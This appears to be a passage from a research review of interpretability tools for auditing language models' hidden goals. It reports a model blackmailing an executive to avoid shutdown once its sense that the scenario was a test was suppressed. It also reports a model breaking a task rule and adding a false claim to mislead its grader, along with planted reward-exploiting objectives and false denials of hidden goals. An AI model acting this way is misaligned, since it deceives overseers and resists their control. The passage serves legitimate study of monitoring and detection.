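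When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder helped when the agent could search all the training data or had none, as is usual for outside auditors. But outside auditors would need access to the weights, because training the autoencoder starts from a copy of the model under investigation. That copy had also learned about the Oxford study, so some descriptions may come from what the copy learned in training rather than from the activation it is given.

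A report succeeded if it showed that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, so success was evidence about the model's knowledge. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of biased behaviours that the agent found. The audit shows that an investigator can read what a model knows and infer its goal from that.

### Whether monitoring goals needs tools aimed at instructions

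PRISM's developers argue that existing readers are badly suited to recovering a model's instructions. A more general argument for specialised tools has four premises:

1. A model's beliefs don't determine what it is trying to do.
2. Its activations contain states that specify what it is trying to do, apart from its beliefs.
3. Tools built to read beliefs and concepts miss these states, or can't distinguish them from descriptions of a goal.
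4. Tools built to read instructions can identify the ones that are operative.

If all four are true, monitoring a model's goals requires tools aimed at instruction-like states.

The random number experiment illustrates why beliefs aren't enough. A model that represents even numbers as rewarded might answer 42 to get the reward or 43 to do as the user asked. But models may also have beliefs about their own goals. The probes trained on FIBS detected many false denials of hidden goals, so an auditor could ask about a suspected goal and check whether the model represents its denial as false. The auditor would have to guess the goal, and the method fails if the model has no belief about it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that the Bird Labs model had no such belief when it spoke to free users. The method would also fail if the auditor asked a "fanatic" whether its behaviour is harmful. The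 first premise is therefore true, but the more a model knows about itself, the less the premise matters in practice.

Knowing the model's goal wouldn't be enough either. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when they removed lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Nanda points out that the removal may work partly by stopping the model from writing that the scenario is a test, since writing this would itself affect what it does next. Even so, a monitor that detected only goals would miss how much the model's behaviour depends on whether it takes the situation to be real.

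The evidence for separate goal states is strongest for short tasks. Function vectors make a model carry out an operation on new words, and "switch" seems to work similarly. For goals learned in training, a model could instead have dozens of separate habits, each triggered by its own context, with no state that represents their common purpose. In the planted-objective model, "reward" and "bias" appeared on all kinds of prompts, which suggests that it does have a shared state. Removing those concepts and checking whether the model still adds chocolate to its recipes would show whether the habits depend on that state.

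PRISM found almost twice as many of the covert goals as the activation oracle did, which seems to support the third premise. Both tools read the same 128 activations from the same layer, so the difference comes from how they were trained and what they were asked to produce. The oracle tended to give a single summary, while the scoring counted individual instructions. This is a reason to train a tool specifically to read goals, but it doesn't show that general tools can't read them. Specialised training doesn't always help. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes.

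General readers can also describe purposes. In one training example, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The autoencoder described this line as a way to mislead the grader. A sentence can express that purpose, whereas the J-lens could offer only separate words such as "trick". The third premise is therefore more plausible for the lens than for readers that write sentences. However, those readers also produce false details, so any single description is weak evidence.

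The fourth premise has the least support, because PRISM lists instructions that the model refused. Its developers propose labelling each instruction by whether the model followed it. This should help, since Gupta and Tembey's probe for whether a model would follow an injection did much better when they trained it on that question. Such labels would still be imperfect, because a model that is always polite appears to follow "be polite" even if the instruction has no effect on it. To show that an instruction has an effect, researchers would have to remove its representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

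Researchers can check whether a tool reads goals acquired in training by testing it on model organisms, whose goals are already known. For example, they could train two models on the same documents about biased reward models and then teach only one to exploit the biases. Both would have learned about the biases, but only one would have the goal of exploiting them. A tool that reads goals should flag only that model, while a tool that mainly reads knowledge would flag both.
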